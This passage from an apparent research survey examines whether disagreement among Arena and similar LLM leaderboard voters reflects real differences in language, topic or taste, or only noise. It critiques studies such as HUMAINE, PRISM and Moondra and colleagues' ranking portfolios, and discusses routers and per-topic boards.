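For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, Polish, Russian and Chinese supply 32 of the 86 votes, which gives a rate of 2 × 0.372 × 0.628, or 46.7%. The highest possible rate is 50%, so all five pairs are close to the maximum. The formula ignores the size of each lead. A 3–2 result among the five Chinese votes counts as much as 5–0, even though changing one vote in a 3–2 result would change the language's favourite.

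The rates also come from the most extreme of 253 pairs, which exaggerates the disagreement. When two models are equally good and all voters are alike, there is a one in eight chance that English votes favor one model and votes in each of the other three languages favor the other. If the 23 models are spaced like the full set, about 70 pairs are within 35 points of each other. Four of the five pairs in the table show this split, but chance would produce it in seven or eight of those 70 pairs if they had as few votes per language as the first row of the table.

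One of the four is harder to dismiss. In Moondra and colleagues' global ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro is at least 108 points ahead of o4-mini, so it should win about 65% of votes between them, counting each tie as half a win. Yet o4-mini came out ahead in the 115 English votes on this pair. If English voters followed the global scores, this would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. Among 253 pairs, one such result could still be a fluke, but it may well be a real exception. The Polish, Russian and Chinese votes on the two models agree with the global ranking.

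Khalaf and colleagues also used 80% of the votes to choose mixtures of models that would do as well as possible in their worst language (see "Can one leaderboard represent groups that disagree?"). On the remaining 20%, these mixtures did better in the weakest languages than the choice based on pooled votes, which was mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best model in every language, no mixture should have a real advantage over it.

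This is the best evidence that language matters, but luck may explain part of the result. The Chinese votes set aside for testing average only about two per pair of models. Khalaf and colleagues define a mixture's guaranteed win rate by its toughest opponent, and with so few votes, any single model will seem to lose badly to some opponent. A mixture of several models averages out some of that bad luck. Luck clearly affects these win rates, because the pooled choice also did about six percentage points worse on new votes than on the votes used to select it.

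### Skill, taste or topic

Even a real difference between languages wouldn't show that their speakers want different things. A model might be worse in one language than in another, voters might have different tastes, or they might ask about different topics. These explanations lead to different advice for someone who usually writes to a chatbot in Polish:

| Explanation | Example | If the person switches to English |
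|---|---|---|
| Skill | One model writes poor Polish | The English ranking applies |
| Taste | Polish voters like shorter answers | The Polish ranking still applies |
| Topic | Polish prompts include less code | Only the subject of the prompt matters |

A model's skill plausibly varies by language. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of a voting site that the French government built to collect French-language preferences, notes that language models often perform worse outside English, partly because English dominates their training data. This changes the ranking in a language such as Polish only if some models lose more than others.

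A difference in topics alone can also reverse the result between languages. Suppose model a beats model b in 70% of votes on coding prompts and 40% of votes on writing prompts, whatever the language. If 60% of English prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, a wins 58% of the English votes. If 20% of Polish prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, a wins 46% of the Polish votes. Model a then leads in English and model b in Polish, even though speakers of both languages would vote the same way on any given prompt.

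Comparing languages within a single task would help rule this out. Moondra and colleagues group votes by language and task, but the groups are too small for this comparison. An analyst could instead take the four languages with the most votes, reweight the votes so that each language has the same mix of tasks, and check whether the reversals shrink. The task labels are broad, though, so Polish and English coding prompts could still differ in difficulty or subject.

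Telling models' skill from voters' taste would require new votes. As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, Arena's prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so the dataset can't show how two models handle the same request in two languages. Researchers could translate one set of prompts into English and Polish, collect the same models' answers in both, and have bilingual people vote on all of them. If the same judges changed their favourite with the language, the cause would probably be skill. If bilingual Poles and native English speakers chose different winners among the same English answers, the cause would more likely be taste.

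## Can disagreement between people be told apart from noise?

An analyst can separate lasting disagreement from noise if the data identify the voters and each person votes several times. Ideally, people would judge the same two models more than once. Recorded traits such as age are a partial substitute, because they can reveal differences between groups but not between people in the same group. Studies with known voters have found signs that preferences differ, especially by age, but it remains unclear how much of the disagreement on Arena is lasting.

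### Asking the same person twice

Suppose model a wins 60% of votes against model b. Two randomly chosen people then cast the same vote 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whatever the reason for the split. How often one person votes the same way twice depends on the reason:

| Voters | Two people agree | One person votes the same way twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
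| Half pick a 90% of the time, half 30% | 52% | 70% |
| 60% always pick a, 40% always pick b | 52% | 100% |

In general, let p(v) be the chance that voter v picks a, and let p̄ be its average over all voters. Two votes by the same person differ with probability 2p(v)(1 − p(v)), and two votes by different people differ with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). Averaging the first expression over voters and subtracting it from the second gives

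disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = 2 × variance of p(v)

The gap is zero only if every voter has the same chance of picking a. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove an equivalent formula and show that anonymous votes reveal only the average, p̄. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about who voted, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much voters' preferences vary, even with unlimited data.

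The formula assumes that the second vote is a fresh judgement. People who remember their first vote may repeat it, which would make noise look like taste, so it helps to wait a few days between votes. Showing the same two answers again tests whether the voter has a stable opinion of those answers, while showing new answers from the same models tests whether the voter tends to prefer one model, which is more relevant to a leaderboard.

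### A score for each model and a deviation for each voter

A Bradley-Terry model can allow for personal taste with one extra term per voter and model:

log-odds that voter v picks i over j = s(i) − s(j) + d(v, i) − d(v, j)

Here s(i) is the score all voters share, and d(v, i) is how much more voter v likes model i than the average voter does. Estimating every d(v, i) separately would take far too many votes, so analysts usually assume these values follow a bell curve around zero and estimate its width. If the width is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

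Repeated votes from the same person show how widely voters' preferences differ, because a voter's deviations from the shared scores carry over from one vote to the next, while noise does not. If someone especially likes model i, that model will tend to do better in all of that person's votes on it than its shared score predicts. The link between two of a person's votes is strongest when they are on the same pair, since the deviations for both models recur, and weaker when they have only one model in common. Exact repeats are therefore the most informative, but an analyst can also learn from votes on overlapping pairs.

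The table shows what to expect when two models are evenly matched on average. In every row, two different people agree 50% of the time. The last column gives the number of repeated votes an analyst needs for about an even chance of ruling out pure noise.

| Typical size of a voter's personal lead | One person votes the same way twice | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | – |
| 87 points | 53% | 1,200 |
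| 174 points | 59% | 130 |
| 347 points | 70% | 25 |

The "typical size" is the standard deviation. A voter with a personal lead of 174 points picks the favourite 73% of the time, so voters in the third row differ considerably, even though they repeat their own votes only 59% of the time. Low consistency therefore doesn't rule out important differences in taste.

Repeated votes can also show how strongly people prefer a model. Suppose 70% of voters value a one point more than b, and 30% value b three points more than a, where one point is one unit of log-odds. Model a wins 53% of votes, but b has the higher average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed to recover the ranking by average value grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value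 between two models.

One of their methods turns a voter's W wins and L losses for a model into an estimate of that voter's preference:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L)

In the example, the average of these estimates favours b once each voter has compared the two models eight times. The method assumes that everyone's votes are equally noisy and that the analyst knows how noisy they are. Arena's voters compare the same pair far fewer than eight times. Aiyer and Shao note that its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes per user on average across all pairs of models.

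### Recovering hidden groups

Voters might instead fall into a few groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with exactly two such groups and at least five models, the exact vote shares on all pairs of models almost always determine both groups' scores, even if the analyst doesn't know who cast each vote.

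Five models matter because they give enough vote shares to solve for the unknowns. With five models, each of the two groups has four free score differences, and the share of voters in the first group brings the total to nine unknowns. Five models form ten pairs, each with its own vote share. Four models give only six vote shares for seven unknowns. Even with many models, some cases can't be solved, such as the earlier one of two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes.

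This theorem assumes the two groups exist, so it is consistent with the earlier conclusion that pooled vote shares can't reveal disagreement. It also requires exact shares. In the earlier example with a 60–40 split between opposed groups, the shares differed from the best single Bradley-Terry fit by only about two percentage points, far less than the 12-point margin of error for an average pair in the Arena 140k dataset.

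Disagreement is much easier to tell apart from noise when we know which votes came from the same person. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) starts by counting each option's wins minus losses in each person's votes. People of the same type should have similar counts on average, so the method can group them approximately and then estimate scores for each group, which are accurate for most people. When there are more people than options, the number of votes needed per person grows roughly with the square of the number of types, but only slowly with the number of people or options. This guarantee assumes that people belong to a few distinct types.

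### HUMAINE: differences by age, ethnicity and politics

The largest study of known voters comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard of 28 models based on votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked the better model, or a tie, on four qualities and overall.

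The researchers recruited people from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A participant could belong to several groups, so Petrova and colleagues fitted one model to all the votes:

advantage of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + (d(i) − d(j)) / √3

Here d(i) is the sum of model i's deviations for the voter's age, ethnicity and political groups. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The fit estimates how much preferences vary with each trait and pulls poorly supported deviations towards zero, which avoids the enormous scores that appeared in the small language groups on Arena. Petrova and colleagues then use census data to weight the groups.

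| Trait | Average difference between a model's group rank and overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. The disagreement therefore affected the order below first place more than it affected which model came first.

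The age difference is probably real, since the groups had similar numbers of votes and the fit shrinks weakly supported deviations. Its practical size is less clear, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a small change in score could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, which may have differed by age.

HUMAINE can't show how much individuals differ within each group. Its 119,890 judgements cover five questions per comparison, so there are about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant. The fitted model also has no term for the individual voter, so if two 30-year-olds with the same ethnicity and politics vote in opposite ways, it treats their disagreement as noise.

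The tie rate varied much more by question than by age. Participants called a tie in 10% of overall judgements but 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations may not reveal differences in safety. For the overall judgement, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest. This rise could mean that older people see less difference between the answers or are less willing to choose.

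### PRISM and Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, showed that a ranking can depend on who takes part. It collected ratings of 21 models from about 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about themselves, then rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked them to have some of their conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

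In a balanced subset of 1,246 people, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States than overall. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Chance may explain part of these shifts. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the results varied so much that any of the top ten models could look like the favourite.

Topic alone doesn't seem to explain the differences. Some participants asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, and still preferred different answers. But a single rating from each person can't show whether these preferences would last.

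Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was the first choice of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of winning when shown with three others. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because voters with identical preferences would pick each of four equally good models only 25% of the time.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has far more data on each person than PRISM, with a median of 67 comparisons per participant against 19. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. An analyst can therefore compare people directly and check whether someone who disagrees with the majority on one prompt also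 does so on others. However, the dataset compares different kinds of answers and isn't designed to rank models.

The same researchers asked 15,000 people in those countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values. For example, one answer to a person coping with loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. People's average choices varied widely within every country. Some of that spread must be noise, because each average rests on only about seven prompts. If everyone chose at random, their averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. Comparing each person's choices on one half of the prompts with their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

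The survey also found that when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences on the two value scales. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model included none that favoured tradition, or none that favoured security over self-expression. Voters who never see an answer they would prefer can't reveal that preference. A leaderboard like Arena may therefore understate how much people differ if all its models write alike.

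### Arena's identified voters

According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, one early Arena release does include anonymised user IDs, one for each of its 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used these IDs to estimate an "ability" for each voter with at least 50 votes. That left 42 of about 13,000 users, who had cast 4,321 votes on 20 models.

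Liu and colleagues multiply the score difference by a number θ(k) for voter k:

P(voter k picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(k)(s(i) − s(j))))

A high ability θ(k) means that voter k reliably picks the language model with the higher score. Zero means the voter is guessing, and a negative value means the voter usually picks the lower-scoring model. Including voter abilities slightly improved predictions. Given one win and one loss, the statistical model assigned the win the higher probability 75.8% of the time with voter abilities and 75.0% without them.

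The small gain doesn't show that the 42 voters had similar tastes, because the formula can't represent someone who likes most of the top models but strongly dislikes one of them. A formula with a separate deviation for each voter and language model could. But each voter cast only about 103 votes, and each language model appears in only about ten of them, so a personal score has a margin of error of roughly 200 points. An analyst could still pool the 42 voters to estimate the typical size of their deviations.

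*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) also analyses individual Arena users, including the topics they ask about. Any ranking for a single user has the same shortage of votes.

### How noisy are the votes?

The agreement rates from the expert check described earlier, often cited as evidence of the quality of Arena votes, are less impressive after accounting for how often the stronger model won. If two voters each vote for GPT-4 Turbo in 80% of battles, they will agree on 68% of battles even if their mistakes and preferences are unrelated. The table applies this calculation to the win rates that LMSYS reported, excluding ties.

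| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | People compared | Actual agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Two experts | 90% | 79% |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and each expert | 73%, 78% | 75%, 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two experts | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and each expert | 74%, 83% | 67%, 71% |

Much of the agreement on these battles comes from GPT-4 Turbo usually being better. The study compared different people's votes, so it can't show how often the same person would have changed their vote. With a sample of 160 battles, the margin of error is around six percentage points.

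*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small study in which ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", so a failure to repeat a preference wasn't always a reversal. Still, these results suggest that when people see only a slight difference between two answers, a large part of their vote is noise.

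Difficult questions seem to make people less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators often contradicted their own judgements or gave circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, especially on harder questions.

Agreement rates also depend heavily on ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time. They chose opposite winners in 10% of cases, and in the other 46% one person called a tie and the other didn't. Counting all 56% of differing verdicts as conflicting preferences would be misleading.

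### Different taste or poor judgement?

Stable disagreement can come from consistent errors as well as differences in taste. A voter may consistently prefer confident answers because they rarely check the facts. Repeated votes can distinguish this person from someone who clicks at random, but not from someone who knowingly values a confident style.

| Voter | Agrees with own earlier votes | Useful response |
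|---|---|---|
| Clicks carelessly | Little more than chance | Give the votes less weight or collect more |
| Consistently misses errors | Often | Check answers against facts or ask experts |
| Has a different taste | Often | Report that preference separately |

Several recent methods estimate how reliable each judge is. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same formula as Liu and colleagues to AI judges, but require every judge's multiplier to be positive. They prove that if we know which judge cast each vote, and the models aren't all equally good, the votes determine both the scores and the multipliers, apart from the choice of zero point and scale.

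In simulations where judges differed in reliability, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit that ignored those differences gave less trustworthy confidence intervals as votes accumulated, because the intervals narrowed while the bias in the scores remained. This is a good reason to model reliability when judges share an order of preference and differ only in how well they recognise it. When judges have different orders, a model that adds only reliability cannot represent the conflict and may treat it as unreliability.

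Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a second term that lets judges favour different models. Each judge's scores combine a consensus, the judge's sensitivity to it, and a remaining pattern of disagreement. In their example, three judges of computer code compare answer A, which is correct but terse, with answer B, which is polished but has a fatal bug. The coding expert has a 62% chance of preferring A, but each of the two general judges has only a 15% chance. Pooling their votes gives A a 31% win rate, and more votes would only make B's lead look more certain.

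The extended model can represent the expert's dissent, but it still places B first in the consensus because most judges prefer it. The statistics don't show that the expert is right, so someone has to run the code to find out. If the judges had disagreed about whether terse code is pleasant to read, there would be no error, and both preferences could be worth reporting.

Filtering out voters who disagree with the majority is risky. Suppose 70% of voters pick model A over model B 80% of the time, and the other 30% pick model B 80% of the time. Model A wins 62% of all votes, a lead of 85 Elo points. Removing the minority raises model A's lead to 241 points. This is an improvement if those voters misunderstood the task, but it hides a real conflict if they want something else.

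Arena's early fraud check had the same problem, because it looked for users whose votes were improbable given how other people had voted. In a test on 50 users, half of them chosen for repetitive or meaningless prompts, the stricter setting flagged 14, of whom 13 were suspicious, and missed the other 12 suspicious users. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that Arena's filters were better suited to catching bots than to separating careful votes from careless ones.

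There may be no clear line between good and bad voters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements varied within a theme in a dataset about harm. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, with no separate cluster of unreliable people. In that case, giving less weight to inconsistent votes makes more sense than excluding everyone below a cutoff. A platform could also show voters a few answers with known errors, which would test their care without penalising them for unusual tastes.

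## Would several rankings serve voters better than one?

Several rankings can serve voters better than one, as long as each voter can find the right ranking before seeing any answers. Moondra and colleagues propose a small set of rankings and report that five cover over 96% of votes. But they match each vote to a ranking only after seeing which model won, and a set of random rankings could do equally well on that measure. Methods that use only the prompt predict new votes better than the global ranking, but the gain is modest when people use them to choose among the strongest models.

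### How a portfolio covers votes

Moondra and colleagues extend the idea of coverage from one ranking to a set of rankings, which they call a portfolio. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. The task is to find the smallest portfolio that covers at least a share ν of the votes for a given margin λ.

Suppose there are six votes and three candidate rankings:

| Ranking | Votes it covers |
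|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most uncovered votes. It starts with A, which covers four of the six votes. B and C each cover one of the two remaining votes, so the algorithm adds both and ends with a portfolio of three rankings, even though B and C alone cover all six votes.

If the smallest possible portfolio has k rankings, the greedy algorithm's portfolio has at most about k × log(νn), up to a constant factor, where n is the number of votes and ν is the target fraction. This guarantee is loose, since the natural logarithm of νn is about 11 with 89,193 votes and a 95% target.

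An integer program can find the smallest portfolio exactly. Let t(j) be 1 if ranking j is in the portfolio and 0 otherwise, and let u(i) be 1 if vote i counts as covered. The program minimises Σ t(j) subject to two conditions:

- Σ u(i) ≥ νn
- u(i) ≤ Σ t(j) for every vote i, summing over the rankings j that cover it

In the example, this gives B and C. Large integer programs can take too long to solve, so Moondra and colleagues let the variables take fractional values, solve that easier problem, and round the answer. Rounding can miss the smallest portfolio. They write that this approach matched or beat the greedy algorithm, but in their results at a 90% threshold, it needed seven rankings and the greedy algorithm needed six.

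### Five rankings and 96% of the votes

The greedy algorithm chose from the global ranking and 388 subpopulation rankings. The abstract gives the 96% figure for "a modest λ", which the paper's coverage chart marks as 0.35, or a 65% chance for the winner. At that threshold, the algorithm chose the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. The global ranking alone covers 21% of votes.

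Stricter thresholds hardly increase the number of rankings needed to cover 95% of votes:

| Lowest probability for the winner | Greedy algorithm | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 65% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 7 |
| 95% | 7 | 7 |

The last row looks suspicious because a 95% chance of winning requires a lead of about 512 Elo points, and the whole global ranking spans only 277. Seven rankings could cover nearly every vote at that level only if their predictions were extreme, as one would expect from groups with too few votes for stable scores.

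Rankings with extreme predictions can cover every decisive vote without using any information about the votes. Suppose one ranking puts the models in an arbitrary order and gives the higher-placed model a 99% chance in every pair, and a second does the same with the order reversed. Every decisive vote agrees with one of the two, so this portfolio covers 100% of votes at any threshold up to 99%. But before a vote, there is no reason to trust one ranking over the other. Choosing between them by coin flip gives an average log loss of 2.31, far worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time.

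Rankings don't need to be opposites to cover most votes. A random order with 99% confidence covers each vote with probability one half. Five independent random orders all miss a vote with probability 1/32, so on average they cover 96.9% of votes. The five selected rankings cover 96%, which is no higher, though they aren't purely random and may contain some real information.

None of the five rankings uses any English votes, although more than half of the dataset is in English. Even if every uncovered vote were in English, they would still cover about 92% of the English votes. Moondra and colleagues take this as evidence that nearly all users fall into five "preference clusters". It would be odd if most English speakers shared their preferences with people asking for Arabic code or Dutch creative ideas. A simpler explanation is that the five confident rankings differ enough that one of them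 matches almost any vote.

An analyst could check this by forming random groups of votes with the same sizes as the 388 real groups, fitting a ranking to each, and running the same greedy algorithm. If five or six of those rankings also covered 95% of votes, the coverage would not be evidence that preferences differ by language or task.

### Choosing six models

In the same paper, Moondra and colleagues also select portfolios of language models, which are closer to what a user needs. At a threshold of 80%, they report that six models chosen with the greedy ranking portfolio cover 61% of votes, compared with 39% for six chosen with the integer program's portfolio and 21% for the top six in the global ranking. Their abstract's claim that a portfolio covers twice as many votes matches the 39% figure.

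A vote compares only two models, so the paper has to estimate what the voter would have thought of the others. It weights each of the 389 rankings by the probability that ranking had assigned to the actual winner, then averages the rankings' predictions of how often a third model would beat that winner. A model covers a vote if it won the vote or if this weighted average is at least 80%. The average model won only about 2% of the decisive votes, so most of the 61% is probably extrapolated from rankings that are often unreliable.

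The three coverage figures also don't seem to be on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1 alone covers 29.5% of votes in the greedy list, but the global top six, which includes DeepSeek-R1, covers only 20.9%. Adding models can't reduce coverage, so the two figures can't come from the same measure. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 16.2% of votes in one list and 10.6% in another. The most likely reason is that each list uses a different set of rankings to infer preferences. Until someone recalculates the three figures the same way, they don't show that the selected models serve twice as many voters.

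The idea behind the selection is still sensible. Three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a user who dislikes one version may well dislike the others. A more varied set of six would probably give more people a model they like.

### Choosing the ranking before the vote

A fair test would choose a ranking for each vote using only information available beforehand, such as the prompt, and would then measure log loss on votes that nobody had used to fit the rankings. The difference from coverage can be large. Take the earlier example of two equally large groups that choose model a over model b 90% and 10% of the time, and suppose a rule identifies a voter's group correctly from 70% of prompts. Among the prompts it assigns to the first group, model a wins

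0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

The best prediction is then 66%, with an average log loss of 0.641. Ignoring the groups gives a loss of 0.693, and knowing them for certain gives 0.325, so the rule achieves about 14% of the possible improvement. A portfolio of the two group rankings would cover every vote at a 90% threshold regardless of how well the rule worked.

Research on routers, which pick a language model for each prompt, shows how wide this gap can be in practice. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives these average scores on tests with known answers:

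| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router, using only the prompt | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Best model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 91.6 |

The best router achieves about a sixth of the improvement that seems possible in hindsight. Part of the remaining gap is due to luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but no router could reliably pick that one. Portfolio coverage also includes luck, because it counts any ranking that happened to match the vote.

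Better routers have closed little of the gap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that most reached similar accuracy. More training data, larger encoders and further fine-tuning improved accuracy by only 1.24 percentage points on average. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and more than 400,000 test items, found that several recent methods, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. It may be possible to tell from a prompt that a question is about algebra, but not which model will make a mistake partway through the solution.

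### Scores for each prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the system that Frick and colleagues built, meets the conditions of a fair test. It replaces each model's single score s(i) with a score s(i, x) that depends on the prompt x. For decisive votes, training minimises

−(1/n) Σ ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(s(w, x) − s(l, x))))]

where w is the winner of a vote, l is the loser and x is the prompt. If the scores ignored the prompt, this would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The system starts from an existing language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each competitor.

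No prompt has enough votes for its own ranking, so the system has to learn from similar prompts. Even a separate ranking for a narrow subject can have too few votes. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for about 0.6% of Arena's prompts. In the Arena 140k dataset, that would be roughly 500 decisive votes spread over 1,326 pairs of models. To rank models for SQL, a language model can also use what it learned from votes on Python or spreadsheet prompts.

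The system predicted held-out votes much better than the global ranking did, and its predictions kept improving with more data and larger models. The router that Frick and colleagues based on the system reached first place on Arena in January 2025. Arena was a demanding test because the votes were new and the router had to choose a model before anyone had seen an answer. Even so, the router's lead over the best single model was only 25 points.

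Arena has since built its own router. Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that the router scored 1,500 points and ranked first overall and in every major category. A faster version scored 1,495 and began answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena's *Multimodal Max* describes a later test on prompts with images, in which the router sent 62% of prompts to the same model. It beat the best single model by 3 points, which is equivalent to winning about 50.4% of votes. When one model is close to the best on most prompts, a router can save time or money but has little room to improve the answers.

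These results reflect differences between prompts more than differences between people, because Prompt-to-Leaderboard gives two voters who type the same prompt the same scores even if they want opposite things. *Personalized Benchmarking* fits a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The users' scores had an average correlation with the overall scores of only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry but 0.43 using Elo, so the amount of apparent disagreement depends on the rating method.

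The lower correlation, 0.04, is probably due in large part to overfitting. An unregularised Bradley-Terry fit can produce enormous scores from a few votes, while Elo starts every model at the same rating and limits how far one vote can move it. The voters' tastes can't explain the difference between 0.04 and 0.43, because both figures describe the same people. The study also found that a user's topics and writing style help predict that user's ranking, which suggests that some of the differences between users are real.

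### Rankings by task and topic

A simpler way to use the prompt is to add an adjustment for each type of task. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for ten models in the Arena 140k dataset:

s(i, x) = b(i) + the sum of c(i, t) over the prompt's task tags t

Here b(i) is model i's base score and c(i, t) is how much tag t raises or lowers that score. Both adjustments apply when a prompt has the tags "code" and "complexity", so the analyst doesn't need a separate ranking for every combination of tags. The researchers also calculated a 95% range for each model's rank.

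The results for two mixtures of tags show a clear preference reversal:

| Model | Rank on complex coding prompts | Rank on creative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 2 (range 1–3) | 9 (range 4–10) |
| Grok 4 | 10 (range 10 only) | 1 (range 1 only) |

These ranges don't overlap in either column, so a single order can't describe both tasks if the formula is right. But the formula may be too simple. With the "code" tag alone, Grok 4 ranks fifth and falls to last only after the formula adds the effects of five other tags. The fit also has 99 free parameters and used only about 3,000 decisive votes, if the ten models met each other as often as the average pair. Testing the formula on unseen votes would show whether the tags' effects add up this way.

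Most results for single tags were much less certain. On prompts tagged only "technical accuracy", Grok 4 could rank anywhere from first to tenth. Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend choosing by cost or speed when the votes can't separate the models, which seems right.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped the prompts in the same dataset into 400 clusters and then into 53 broader topics. They compared how models ranked by win rate within each topic with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance and server storage, but 0.70 for web development and 0.60 for data processing.

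Chance explains some of these differences. In a topic of average size, each model has about 70 decisive votes, so the correlation would be just under 0.9 even if the true order were the same in every topic. In a topic a third of that size, it would be about 0.7. The figures for the most unusual topics therefore need to be compared with figures from random sets of votes of the same size.

MiniMax M1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths. It won 138 decisive votes on maths prompts and lost 30, an 82% win rate that is much too high to be chance. It also ranked fourth for the accuracy of its answers, as judged by two AI systems. Someone choosing a model for maths in mid-2025 from the global ranking alone would have missed it.

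Even a maths ranking based on votes doesn't rank models purely by correctness. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 maths prompts with definite answers. In 23% of them, only one of the two models was right, and voters chose that model 74% of the time. When both were right, voters picked a winner in 56% of cases, presumably because they preferred one explanation. Dividing votes by topic removes one source of disagreement, but voters' mistakes and tastes still affect the rankings.

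### Arena's category boards

Arena already publishes separate boards for tasks, languages and occupations. Each is a Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to part of the votes, and a reader can choose one before typing a prompt. The board for software and IT services is large enough to be useful, with 3,086,586 votes on 22 November 2026, about a third of the overall total.

The table compares how far some models were behind the leader on Arena's overall and software boards. The same four models led both boards, with Gemini 4 Carbon first on each, but the order changed below them. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth overall and ninth for software, while the older Claude Opus 4.7, also at high effort, was tenth overall and fifth for software.

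| Model | Points behind overall | Points behind for software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 20 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 26 | 9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51 | 33 |

The reversal between the two Claude models is too small to matter much and could easily be chance. Opus 5.5 leads by 6 points overall and trails by 6 for software, so the higher-ranked model would win only about 51% of votes on either board.

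MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the cheaper alternative to Gemini 4 Carbon mentioned earlier, should win about 47% of votes against the leader for software, compared with 43% overall, so a programmer has a better reason to choose it than the overall board suggests. The same pattern holds for all six inexpensive models that Arena lists on both boards' charts of the best scores for the cost, which makes it less likely to be a fluke.

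### The cost of more boards

A board with a quarter as many votes has confidence intervals about twice as wide. The German board that Arena (2026) published on 31 March had 116,710 votes for 245 models. Its leader had only 171 votes and a score of 1,518 ± 47, and could have ranked anywhere from first to 30th. A German speaker who picked that model because it was first might have done better using the overall board.

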